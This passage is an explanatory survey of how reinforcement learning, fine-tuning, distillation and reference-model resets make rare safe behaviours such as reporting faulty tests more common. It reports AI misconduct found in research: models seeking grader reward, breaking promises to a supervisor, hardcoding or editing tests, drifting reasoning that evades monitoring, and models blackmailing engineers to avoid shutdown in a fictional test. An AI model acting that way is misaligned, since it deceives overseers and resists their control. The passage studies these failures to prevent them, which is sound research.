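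The researchers first checked this in a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers each. The reward depended on an answer's quality, and the researchers varied the correlation between quality and an unrewarded trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, even though the reward function stayed the same. If none of the answers showed the trait, it could not become more common.

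Their language model experiment tested sycophancy, here the tendency to adopt a user's suggested answer. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered multiple-choice arithmetic problems with a hint from the user. The hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

The hints' accuracy affects whether training favours following them. As a rough calculation, suppose a model follows the hint on half the questions and gets 40% right when it works out the answer itself. If the hints are right 90% of the time, following them earns 0.5 more on average, so training favours it. If they are right 10% of the time, following them earns 0.3 less. On any question where both methods reach the correct answer, the rewards are equal.

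Soubki and colleagues measured sycophancy on 512 separate questions, each shown with two different wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a given wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested the other one. Summed over 100 updates, the equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. This is good evidence for the equation, but the model was very small. The calculation also needs the model's probabilities after each update, so it explains past changes and can't by itself forecast the rest of a run.

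Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar aim. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to help developers identify which pressure makes a misaligned trait spread, so that they can change that part of training instead of suppressing the trait afterwards. The researchers verified the framework empirically in several reinforcement learning setups and models.

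The variety of the training tasks can also affect which traits spread. A strategy that works in many environments, such as working out what will earn reward, can gain from updates in all of them, while a trick that works in only one environment gains only from updates there. Suppose a developer runs 1,200 updates, each of which adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a successful strategy. If all the updates are in one environment, a trick that works only there and a general strategy each gain 12. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gains only 0.12, from 12 updates. The general strategy still gains 12, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

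Varied training is the standard remedy for a model that has learned a narrow trick, and this calculation doesn't contradict that. But it suggests that variety alone is a poor defence against a bad strategy that is general. "Report any test that contradicts the specification" and "find out what the grader checks" are both general strategies, so varied training favours both over narrow tricks. If the two earn equal scores everywhere, variety doesn't favour one over the other.

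Unrewarded properties can also move away from anything the starting model did. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studies the strange, seemingly nonsensical wording in some models' written reasoning, which doesn't affect a reward based only on correct final answers. Koller proves that RLVR places no limit on how far this wording can drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does, and finds that the drift arises when the training tasks require reasoning the base model can't already be made to produce. So an early lead matters most when training selects among behaviours the model already has. When training has to build a new behaviour, the reference model may be a poor guide to the properties that come with it. Drift in the wording affects safety directly because developers read the written reasoning to check for cheating.

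Koller also proves that one can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward. The trade-off resembles the one for a KL penalty.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is the most important example of a strategy that can earn the same reward as the intended one. A model that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward produces the same outputs as a model that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

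Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A model can seek reward without hacking it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that considers hardcoding the answers to some tests but decides against it because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it. Reward hacking also doesn't require reward-seeking, since a simple game-playing program can exploit a flaw in its score without any concept of reward.

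*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two strategies by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers fine-tune two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while company leaders value honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. In both cases, a model that follows its developers should do what the leaders want, and a reward-seeker should do what the grader rewards. The researchers use documents because a capable model might disbelieve such a claim in a prompt, or recognize it as a test.

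They applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its work only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
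| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap in broken promises between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. At the late checkpoint, documents about a grader that rewarded completion left the rate of broken promises at 87%, close to what it was before the extra fine-tuning, while documents about a grader that rewarded honesty nearly eliminated them. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general, which would make the individual percentages harder to interpret than the gap.

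Coding style was a more neutral test. In the documents, for example, the grader preferred one way of writing a loop and users or company leaders preferred another. OpenAI's account of the work describes a further control that used a fictional EU regulation. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader during training. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties. The trend therefore seems specific to graders rather than a sign that the model was becoming readier to believe invented documents, although its strength varied between evaluations.

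Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it raised the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 percentage points to 86.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 suits this test because it is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The result is enough to reject the idea that RLVR always produces reward-seeking, but it is weaker evidence against the o3 result, because the two models had different starting points and different training. If early habits matter as much as the toy models suggest, we should expect the results to differ. A series of runs that varied only the starting model or only the amount of training would be much more informative than either study alone.

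The o3 experiment also doesn't show why reward-seeking grew. It may have started out more common than an equally rewarded alternative, or it may have earned more reward because some graders were flawed. Better graders would remove the second cause but not the first, since even a perfect grader would give a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model the same reward.

This complicates any plan to reward honest reports of planted faults. A model trained that way might report a fault because the test is wrong, or because it has learned that graders look for reports. Either motive could produce high scores, including those in OpenAI's beneficial-trait study. Developers could apply the document method to the trained model, telling one copy that graders reward reports and the other that graders reward passing the tests. If the second copy's reporting rate fell sharply, the model's honesty would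 depend on its beliefs about the grader.

### How a suppressed policy can return

Suppose training does favour the safe policy and makes the unsafe one very rare. Wolf and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that this may not be enough. They treat a language model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components. The text so far acts as evidence about which component is writing, so each component's weight changes with the context:

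new odds = old odds × (probability of the text under one component / its probability under the other)

Suppose the badly behaved component has a weight of one in a million, but the context is a million times more probable under it than under the well-behaved component. The two are then about equally likely to generate the next sentence. Wolf and colleagues conclude that if training reduces a behaviour without eliminating it, some context can still bring it back, and that longer contexts can overcome a smaller starting weight.

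The argument assumes that the components remain intact and that the context contains evidence that distinguishes them. Barzdukas and colleagues' model meets both conditions unusually well because the opening words identify the policy. In an ordinary model, training may alter the unsafe component as well as reduce its weight, and if two policies write almost identical text, a context provides little evidence to distinguish them. Developers can also limit which contexts reach a model, or monitor its behaviour in them.

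The same arithmetic applies to safe behaviour. An honest policy that the base model almost never follows can become common when the context strongly suggests it, as Pythia's refusals did when the prompt described a polite assistant. But a policy that depends on its context can disappear when the context changes. For example, an agent that reports faulty tests only when given careful instructions may stop doing so late in a long task, after thousands of lines of its own work have weakened the effect of those instructions.

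## Demonstrations from outside the model

Reinforcement learning can reward an honest report only after the model has written one. SFT doesn't require the model to write one first, because it raises the probability of reports that someone else has written. SFT also has no penalty for moving away from the reference model, and its loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of the demonstrations. If 90% of the demonstrations for some kind of task contain a report, a model that fits them perfectly will report 90% of the time on that kind of task, whatever its starting rate.

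### How quickly SFT learns

SFT maximizes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives each demonstration. Take the model with two options, a report with probability p and everything else. The slope of ln p with respect to the log-odds θ is 1 − p, so if every demonstration is a report,

dθ/dt = 1 − p

dp/dt = p(1 − p)²

Integrating from a starting rate p₀ to 50% gives

T = ln[(1 − p₀)/p₀] + 2 − 1/(1 − p₀)

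For a one-in-a-million behaviour, T is about 15 units of time, compared with about a million for policy gradient. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 7 units to T. Policy gradient is slower only because it moves θ at the rate p(1 − p), where the extra factor of p is the probability that the model samples a report.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a similar gap for a linear model trained in small steps on inputs that have nothing in common. Reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own responses, while SFT takes at most on the order of ln(1/σ). For a pass-or-fail reward, σ² is p(1 − p), so the two times again grow roughly like 1/p and ln(1/p). In the paper's experiments, a higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature and a larger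 entropy bonus did not improve on ordinary reinforcement learning, but an initial phase of SFT was highly effective.

### What the two-option model leaves out

A real demonstration is a single text of hundreds or thousands of tokens. SFT raises the score of each demonstrated token in proportion to 1 minus its probability, so the model learns most from tokens to which it gave low probability. This helps if the agent would write a good report once it had begun one, because training then concentrates on the decision to stop and report. But the demonstrator's punctuation and favourite phrases also have low probability, so the model learns those too.

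The calculation also assumes that reporting is always right. As in reinforcement learning, the data need to include cases where the tests are sound, here with demonstrations of the agent fixing its own program. SFT has no grader to catch a mistake, so it raises the probability of an inaccurate report as quickly as that of an accurate one. The equations also don't cover side effects on other tasks, which can be large.

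### Who writes the demonstrations

People are the most obvious source of demonstrations. Programmers can write a good bug report in a few minutes, but an agent's demonstration also has to include its commands, their output and its reasoning along the way. Qu and colleagues describe the long reasoning that models now produce as prohibitively expensive to collect from people.

A stronger model can easily write complete demonstrations, but a better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on safety reasoning written by seven teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers, but their students were not consistently safer. Learning from the smallest teacher cut the 14-billion-parameter student's score on general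 tests by about half.

The model can also produce its own demonstrations. Without a special prompt, a one-in-a-million behaviour takes about a million attempts per demonstration, but a suitable prompt can make it far more common, as happened with Pythia's refusals. If instructions about faulty tests raise the reporting rate to one half, each demonstration takes two attempts on average. If they raise it only to one in a thousand, collecting 1,000 demonstrations still takes about a million attempts.

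### Training away the prompt

In the last method, a developer adds instructions to the prompt that make the safe response likely, samples responses and discards the bad ones. The developer then deletes the instructions and trains the model to give the remaining responses to the original prompt, so that the safe behaviour becomes common without the instructions.

Anthropic used a version of this in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which started with a model trained only to be helpful and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and next to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The rewritten answer tells the user that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy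 and might be illegal.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" had a model criticise and revise its own responses four times for each of 182,831 prompts, using one of 16 written principles drawn at random each time. The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. The paper then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompts paired with the revisions from every round, adding ordinary helpful answers to the training data to keep the model useful.

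Bai and colleagues write that the main purpose of this stage was to change the model's responses easily, "to reduce the need for exploration" and to shorten the reinforcement learning that followed. The resulting model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human judgements of harm. Reinforcement learning with an AI judge then made it much less harmful. The experiment doesn't show how much the supervised stage reduced exploration, because the comparison runs differed in both their starting model and their reward model. For their other runs, Bai and colleagues dropped an earlier step that had trained a prompt's effects into the model, because reinforcement learning improved the models so much more than that step did. A supervised stage probably matters less when the starting model already shows the behaviour fairly often.

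OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a similar procedure for models that reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI first trained such a model to be helpful, without safety data. It then put the relevant part of its safety rules into the prompt, so that the model cited the rules in its reasoning. A second model, which was also given the rules, filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts and used SFT on the reasoning and the answers to give the model what OpenAI calls "a strong prior for safe reasoning". After that, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that also had access to the rules.

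Constitutional AI discarded the criticisms and trained only on the revised answers. Deliberative alignment keeps the reasoning, so its demonstrations also show why an answer is right. If an agent is given a faulty test, the demonstration could include the comparison between the test and the specification that justifies reporting the fault.

### What laboratories reported in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI kept this structure for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues write that SFT "instills the correct initial behavior" and reinforcement learning refines it. The demonstrations cover full answers, refusals that offer alternatives, and answers that give general guidance but leave out dangerous detail. During reinforcement learning, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero.

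In a controlled comparison with a model trained to comply or refuse, a model trained with the new method was safer on requests whose purpose was unclear. On malicious requests it was about as safe, and its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The two models differed in both stages of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the demonstrations.

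Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe the standard approach as fine-tuning on demonstrations that follow a written specification. Anthropic's current specification is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company says plays a crucial role in training.

Anthropic also found that demonstrations alone can fall short. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reuses a fictional test in which earlier models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses lowered it to 3%. The odds of blackmail fell by a factor of about 1.6 with the plain demonstrations and about 9 with those that included deliberation.

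The deliberation probably helped the model apply the lesson to a situation it had not seen. This is supported by another result, in which 3 million tokens of the model advising users who face ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test itself. In the advice data, the user rather than the model could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. Anthropic concludes, in a version of the post carried by MarketNews, that teaching principles and demonstrating behaviour together appears to work best.

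Anthropic then ran reinforcement learning for harmlessness on small models that had first been trained on different data, and the better-aligned ones kept their lead throughout. The company's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this test, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. Several changes to training contributed to that improvement, so it doesn't measure the effect of demonstrations alone.

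### Adding a demonstration to each group

The two stages can be combined. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds demonstrations to reinforcement learning with a method called LUFFY. For each mathematics problem, the model in training produces seven solutions, and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, supplies an eighth as a demonstration. If the model's seven attempts all fail, the average score is 1/8, so the demonstration has an advantage of 7/8 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −1/8. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero. The model therefore imitates the demonstration only on problems it can't yet solve reliably.

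In the first version of the method, the update to each demonstrated token was proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the token's current probability. The model therefore learned mainly from tokens it already found likely and little from unlikely ones, which is a problem for rare behaviour. Yan and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the update by 0.1/(p + 0.1)², which strengthens it for unlikely tokens. The table compares the resulting weights, leaving out the advantage.

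| Probability of the demonstrated token | SFT | First version | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 32 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 1.0 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

The correction multiplies the weight of a very unlikely token by about ten, but the weight is still proportional to the token's probability, p. LUFFY should work well for a report that takes four steps, each with a 1 in 32 chance. But if nearly all of the rarity comes from one token that starts the report, LUFFY would at first learn that token about 100,000 times more slowly than SFT.

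After training on about 45,000 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.1 on six mathematics tests with LUFFY, 45.5 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 48.2 with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. On three tests of science and general knowledge, it averaged 57.8 with LUFFY, 57.3 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 44.8 with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues attribute the 44.8 to "superficial and rigid imitation" during SFT. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on a set of hard problems. The reward collapsed to zero under ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily under LUFFY.

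### Starting from part of a solution

Two methods from January 2026 use demonstrations by giving the model the first part of a correct solution and letting it write the rest. Both use reinforcement learning to reward a correct ending, but don't train the model on the part it was given.

For the four-step report, this splits up the search much as a reward for each step does, but works backwards from the end. An agent that starts after the third step has only the fourth left to learn. Once it has learned that, training can start it after the second step, and so on back to the beginning.

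POPE, by Qu and colleagues, takes its openings from human solutions. They chose mathematics problems that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening from which the model could succeed at least once, then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without the opening. All scores below are for problems without an opening.

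| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| SFT on complete human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 13.6%, so it could solve some of these problems despite the 128 failures. POPE's advantage was much larger when the training set also included 1,000 easier problems. Adding them lowered ordinary reinforcement learning's score on the hard problems to 2.2%, while POPE still reached 14.0%.

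The poor result for SFT shows that a correct demonstration can be a bad training target. Human solutions differ greatly in style from the model's own reasoning, and imitating them disrupted skills the model already had. Reinforcement learning after SFT made hardly any more of the hard problems solvable than reinforcement learning alone. Qu and colleagues also tried LUFFY with the human solutions but couldn't get it to train stably.

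Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, take the openings from the model itself. Their method, PrefixRL, samples solutions to each problem until one is correct, then cuts that solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. They applied it to 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. PrefixRL reached the same training reward twice as fast as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, counting the computation used to find the solutions. Its final accuracy on the training problems was more than 45 points higher. Openings written by a Qwen model helped Llama just as much, so the solutions don't have to come from the model being trained.

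Training only on problems with an opening also improved performance on the same problems without one, which is surprising because the model seldom writes such openings itself. The model also did more than copy the openings. On one problem, about 90% of its solutions initially used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which many of the openings mentioned. During training, it gradually switched to a theorem that fewer than 2% of its solutions had used at first.

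Qu and colleagues give a partial explanation. Reasoning models often return to earlier steps and check them, so a model that starts halfway through a solution also practises parts of the beginning. When they told the model not to restate or revisit the opening it was given, it solved more problems with that help but fewer without it.

Both methods trained models only on mathematics, and their success may not carry over to an agent that struggles with a single decision. If the opening ends just after the agent has decided to report the test, training rewards it for finishing the report, which it could already do, and doesn't update the decision. If the opening ends just before the decision, finding a run in which the agent reports the test is as hard as before. The methods would work only if practice at finishing reports also made the agent more likely to begin them, which nobody has shown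 for this kind of behaviour.

### A teacher that grades the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the training text itself, and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at each step. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student can learn from this without writing a report, as long as its response reaches a point where the teacher would have started one.

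How quickly it learns depends on which way round the training measures KL divergence. Let the teacher report with probability t and log-odds θₜ. If the divergence averages over the student's probabilities, the student's log-odds rise at the rate

p(1 − p) · (θₜ − θ)

If the loss averages over the teacher's probabilities, the student learns a behaviour at a rate of t − p, where t and p are the teacher's and student's probabilities of producing it. For a behaviour that the student produces one time in a million and the teacher 99% of the time, this rate is about 0.99, compared with about 0.00002 when the loss averages over the student's probabilities. Averaging over the student brings back the slow start of policy gradient, even though the teacher almost always gives the right answer. A developer who wants to teach a rare behaviour should therefore average over the teacher.

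In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested distillation as preparation for reinforcement learning. The student was Qwen3-8B and the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers compared three starting points under the same later training, using average scores on eight reasoning benchmarks.

| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
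|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 |

The distilled model started level with the others but ended far ahead. Its coverage was no better than the unprepared model's, with a pass@64 of 80.0% compared with 80.4% on a shared set of prompts. Pass@k before training is therefore an incomplete guide to what reinforcement learning will achieve.

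Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation brought the student closer to the teacher while leaving other continuations possible. At words that mark a step in reasoning, the distilled model's entropy was 1.05, close to the unprepared model's 0.97, while SFT reduced it to 0.24. They did not test this possible explanation by changing entropy alone.

A second experiment, with models that also process images, supports the choice of divergence. Averaging over the student scored slightly higher before reinforcement learning (60.7 against 60.2), but averaging over the teacher scored higher afterwards (64.9 against 63.0).

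None of these tasks involved a rare behaviour. The starting model solved 80% of problems within 64 attempts, so reinforcement learning had plenty of successes to reward from the start. Coverage probably matters much more when the starting model almost never succeeds than it did here.

### Copying the form without the judgement

Pathmanathan and Huang's student models learned to write out safety reasoning like their teachers' but were less safe, sometimes following the reasoning with a harmful answer. The researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt that had produced a harmful answer. For many of these prompts, more than half of the responses were safe, so the students had learned the safe behaviour but didn't show it consistently.

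The harmful answers were also closer to the student's behaviour before safety training. On average, the trained and original models' token probabilities differed less on harmful answers than on safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang used a related measure to pick, from eight responses, the one on which the two models' internal activations differed most. This reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three sets of hostile prompts, but lowered scores on two general tests by 8% and 11%. After reinforcement learning, the same selection still reduced successful attacks by 22% to 48%, so this training had not removed the old behaviour either.

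In the faulty-test example, the equivalent failure would be an agent that writes a careful paragraph about honesty and then edits the test file. A developer should therefore measure what the agent does to the files as well as what it writes about them.

### Mistakes off the demonstrated path

Demonstrations usually show tasks that go well. An agent that makes a mistake enters a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose it leaves the demonstrated path with a probability of 1% at each step and never returns. On average, it will spend about 2 steps of a 20-step task off the path, but about 7 steps of a 40-step task. For short tasks, the number of steps off the path grows roughly with the square of the task's length.

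On-policy distillation addresses this because the teacher responds to text the student has written. Dong and colleagues compared it with distillation on the teacher's text, using the teacher's full probabilities in both cases. After reinforcement learning, distillation on the student's text scored higher, by 5.7 points when the divergence was averaged over the teacher's probabilities and by 1.1 when it was averaged over the student's.

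Developers can also write demonstrations that begin after a mistake. For example, a demonstration might start after an agent has changed the expected value in a test, then show it restoring the file and admitting the change. Such demonstrations are especially important for teaching confession, since an agent that always follows the good demonstrations has no mistakes to confess.

### Forgetting and lost variety

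SFT tends to weaken a model's other abilities more than training on the model's own samples does. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, imitating human solutions made the model worse even at other mathematics problems. Safe behaviour can weaken in the same way. Yong and Bach found that after harmless training on mathematics or code, reasoning models would justify complying with harmful requests, for example by assuming that someone asking how to steal credit card details was a security professional. Mixing in examples of the abilities worth keeping, as Bai and colleagues did with helpful answers, is a sensible precaution.

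Narrow demonstrations also limit what reinforcement learning can achieve afterwards. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, drew two training sets of equal size from one pool of correct solutions, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and one with similar ones. After the same reinforcement learning, OLMo3-7B solved 1,133 puzzles only when trained on the varied set and 53 only when trained on the similar set. On puzzle types absent from the demonstrations, the varied set raised the share solved within eight attempts by 16.9 points.

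Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied demonstrations give more prompts a mixture of successes and failures, which reinforcement learning needs. Before reinforcement learning, a model trained on varied solutions had both successes and failures on 35 of 64 mathematics prompts, compared with 30 for one trained on similar solutions. This difference is too small to confirm this explanation, but the gain after training is large. Their results cover puzzles and mathematics.

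Using a prompted copy of the model as the teacher can narrow its behaviour further. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, study a teacher that is the same model with a correct solution in its prompt. If one correct response starts out k times as likely as another, their ratio at the optimum is

k · exp[(i₁ − i₂)/(1 + β)]

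Here i₁ and i₂ are the average increases in each response's log-probability when the teacher is given a correct solution. Suppose the solution makes a common response eight times as likely and an unusual one twice as likely. With β = 0, the ratio of the common response's probability to the unusual one's grows by a factor of four, whereas the exponential tilt would leave it unchanged.

On a task of finding paths through a graph, the self-taught model did well with one attempt but gained little from further attempts. It failed completely on a set of graphs designed to require more than the easy routes it had learned. An agent that knows only one way to recognize a faulty test could fail similarly when the evidence of a fault looks different.

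### When nobody can demonstrate the behaviour

Every method here needs a source that can produce the safe behaviour, and usually a judge that can tell good examples from bad. Both exist for a planted faulty test, because a capable model can write the report and a program can check it.

Other behaviour is harder to demonstrate, such as expressing doubt about questions the student model can't answer reliably. A person or stronger model that can answer a question will write a confident demonstration, and a student that can't will learn to sound equally confident. The right demonstration therefore depends on which questions the student can answer. A developer could sample many answers from the student to each question and write demonstrations that express doubt where those answers disagree.

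The prompting method can't bring out a skill that the model lacks. If the model can't recognize that an expected value is wrong, telling it to report such errors will produce false reports or none. Qu and colleagues expect the same difficulty with mathematics problems that require knowledge their model doesn't have, and suggest that training directly on the solutions may be necessary in those cases.

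Demonstrations are hardest to write for tasks that exceed what people or existing models can do. People may be unable to write down the safest way to complete such a task, even if they could recognize an unsafe way. A developer could instead demonstrate a more modest behaviour, such as stopping and asking for help, and rely on reinforcement learning with a grader for the rest.

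## Changing the reference model

Demonstrations also change the starting point for later reinforcement learning. According to *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), the reference model is usually the SFT model, and optimization starts from it. Suppose SFT raises the model's rate of honestly reporting a faulty test from one in a million to one in ten. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then reports the fault almost every time, compared with 2.2% of the time without SFT.

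Developers can also replace the reference during reinforcement learning, anchor to several models at once, or change the base model's training text.

### What repeated resets aim at

Suppose training pauses, the current policy becomes the new reference, and training resumes with the same reward and the same β. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after n rounds is

πₙ(y) ∝ πₙ₋₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(n · r(y)/β)

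So n rounds at β have the same target as one round at β/n. The table shows how the probability of a report, initially one in a million, changes over five rounds at β = 0.25, with a reward of 1 for reports and 0 for everything else.

| Rounds completed | Reporting rate | Groups of 16 with at least one report | Divergence from that round's reference | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
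| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.0016% | – | – |
| 1 | 1 in 18,000 | 0.09% | 0.0002 nats | 0.0002 nats |
| 2 | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0.009 nats | 0.02 nats |
| 3 | 14% | 91% | 0.4 nats | 1.5 nats |
| 4 | 90% | nearly 100% | 1.5 nats | 12.1 nats |
| 5 | 99.8% | nearly 100% | 0.1 nats | 13.8 nats |

A single round at β = 0.05 would end at the same 99.8%. Each round moves the policy at most 1.5 nats from that round's reference, but the final policy is 13.8 nats from the original reference. A developer who monitors only the divergence from the current reference would badly underestimate how far the model has moved.

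The rounds help in practice because each one can begin with fresh samples from the updated model. Best-of-N selection and the usual form of DPO learn from responses that the reference model wrote. A developer would need about a million responses for each report in the first round, about 18,000 in the second, 340 in the third and 7 in the fourth. In a single round at β = 0.05, every example would have to come from the original model.

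The benefit is smaller for algorithms such as GRPO, which already sample from the current policy. Resets don't help any of these methods find the first report, because the penalty hardly affects the slow early stage of training.

Resets can also make a flawed reward more harmful, as lowering β does. The earlier grader gives slightly more reward to reports that blame the wrong test. With that grader and β = 0.1, the reports are mostly accurate after two rounds but almost all wrong after ten.

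However, the developer can change the reward between rounds. By reading a sample of responses after the second round, they would find that about one in 14 is a wrong report. If they then correct the grader to give wrong reports a reward of 0, one more round makes accurate reports about 300,000 times as common as wrong ones.

### Resets in long training runs

*Scaling Up RL* reports that as training continued, the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and the updates became smaller, even though β was only 0.0001. The developers therefore reset the reference model to a recent copy of the policy whenever validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. They also cleared the optimizer's state, the running averages of past updates that it uses to set the size of the next one.

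Near the end of the first of eight runs, training became unstable and scores fell. The second run used the same setup after a reset, and scores rose again. Coding performance also recovered from a sharp decline after another reset. The resets seem to have helped, but each one both replaced the reference model and cleared the optimizer, so their effects can't be separated. Later runs also changed the training data, the reward and the number of responses per prompt.

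*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) uses resets to teach a model to reason in a new language. Training raises the required share of that language in stages. In the late stages, where nearly all the reasoning must be in the new language, the method resets the reference model and applies a KL penalty. Performance dropped substantially without the reset and the penalty, but the experiment removed both together, so it doesn't show how much the reset contributed.

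A developer could use similar stages for the faulty test, starting with obvious faults and resetting the reference before moving to subtler ones. Each later stage would begin from a model that already often reports the faults in slightly easier tasks.

### Keeping good responses within reach

Resets may also prevent training from losing a behaviour the model already has. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Ordinary policy gradient training first makes that response exponentially rare, although the average reward rises throughout, and then needs exponentially many updates to recover it. This failure, which they call coverage collapse, occurs even with exact gradients.

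A penalty tied to the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. For the policy to come within ε of the highest possible reward, β must be at most roughly proportional to ε. A penalty that weak has little effect until the best response has almost disappeared.

If the reference model is reset between rounds, each round can use a strong penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to a model that still produces the best response, and successive rounds add up to a large improvement. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues that reset the reference every 100 steps, the best response kept becoming more common and training converged faster.

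For policies that adjust weights on fixed features, the total number of samples and updates provably depends on how often the base model gives the best response. Best-of-N selection has a similar guarantee. Resets can stop training from making a reachable behaviour harder to reach, but they can't make up for a base model that rarely produces it.

The developers of models such as Kimi K2 reportedly dropped the KL penalty. But Huang and colleagues find that the loss used for the Kimi models implicitly keeps each update near the most recent policy, much as an explicit penalty with resets would. A model trained without a fixed reference can therefore still be anchored to one that changes during training.

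### Several references at once

A developer may have one model that writes good code and another that reliably reports faults. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, derive the optimal policy when the penalty is a weighted average of the divergences from several references. It is an exponential tilt of their weighted geometric mean. For two references with weights α and 1 − α, the combined reference is

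π_ref(y) ∝ π₁(y)^α · π₂(y)^(1−α)

Suppose the first model reports once in a million attempts, the second reports 99% of the time, and both have equal weight. If reporting and not reporting are the only two outcomes, the combined reference reports about 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then reports 99.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% when the first model is the only reference.

With the geometric mean, a response that has zero probability under one reference also has zero probability under the combination. A very small probability has a similar but weaker effect. If the first model reported only once in a trillion attempts, the optimal rate in the example would fall to 18%. This helps against unsafe behaviour, because a reference that rarely cheats can make cheating rare even if the other cheats often. But one poor reference can also suppress safe behaviour.

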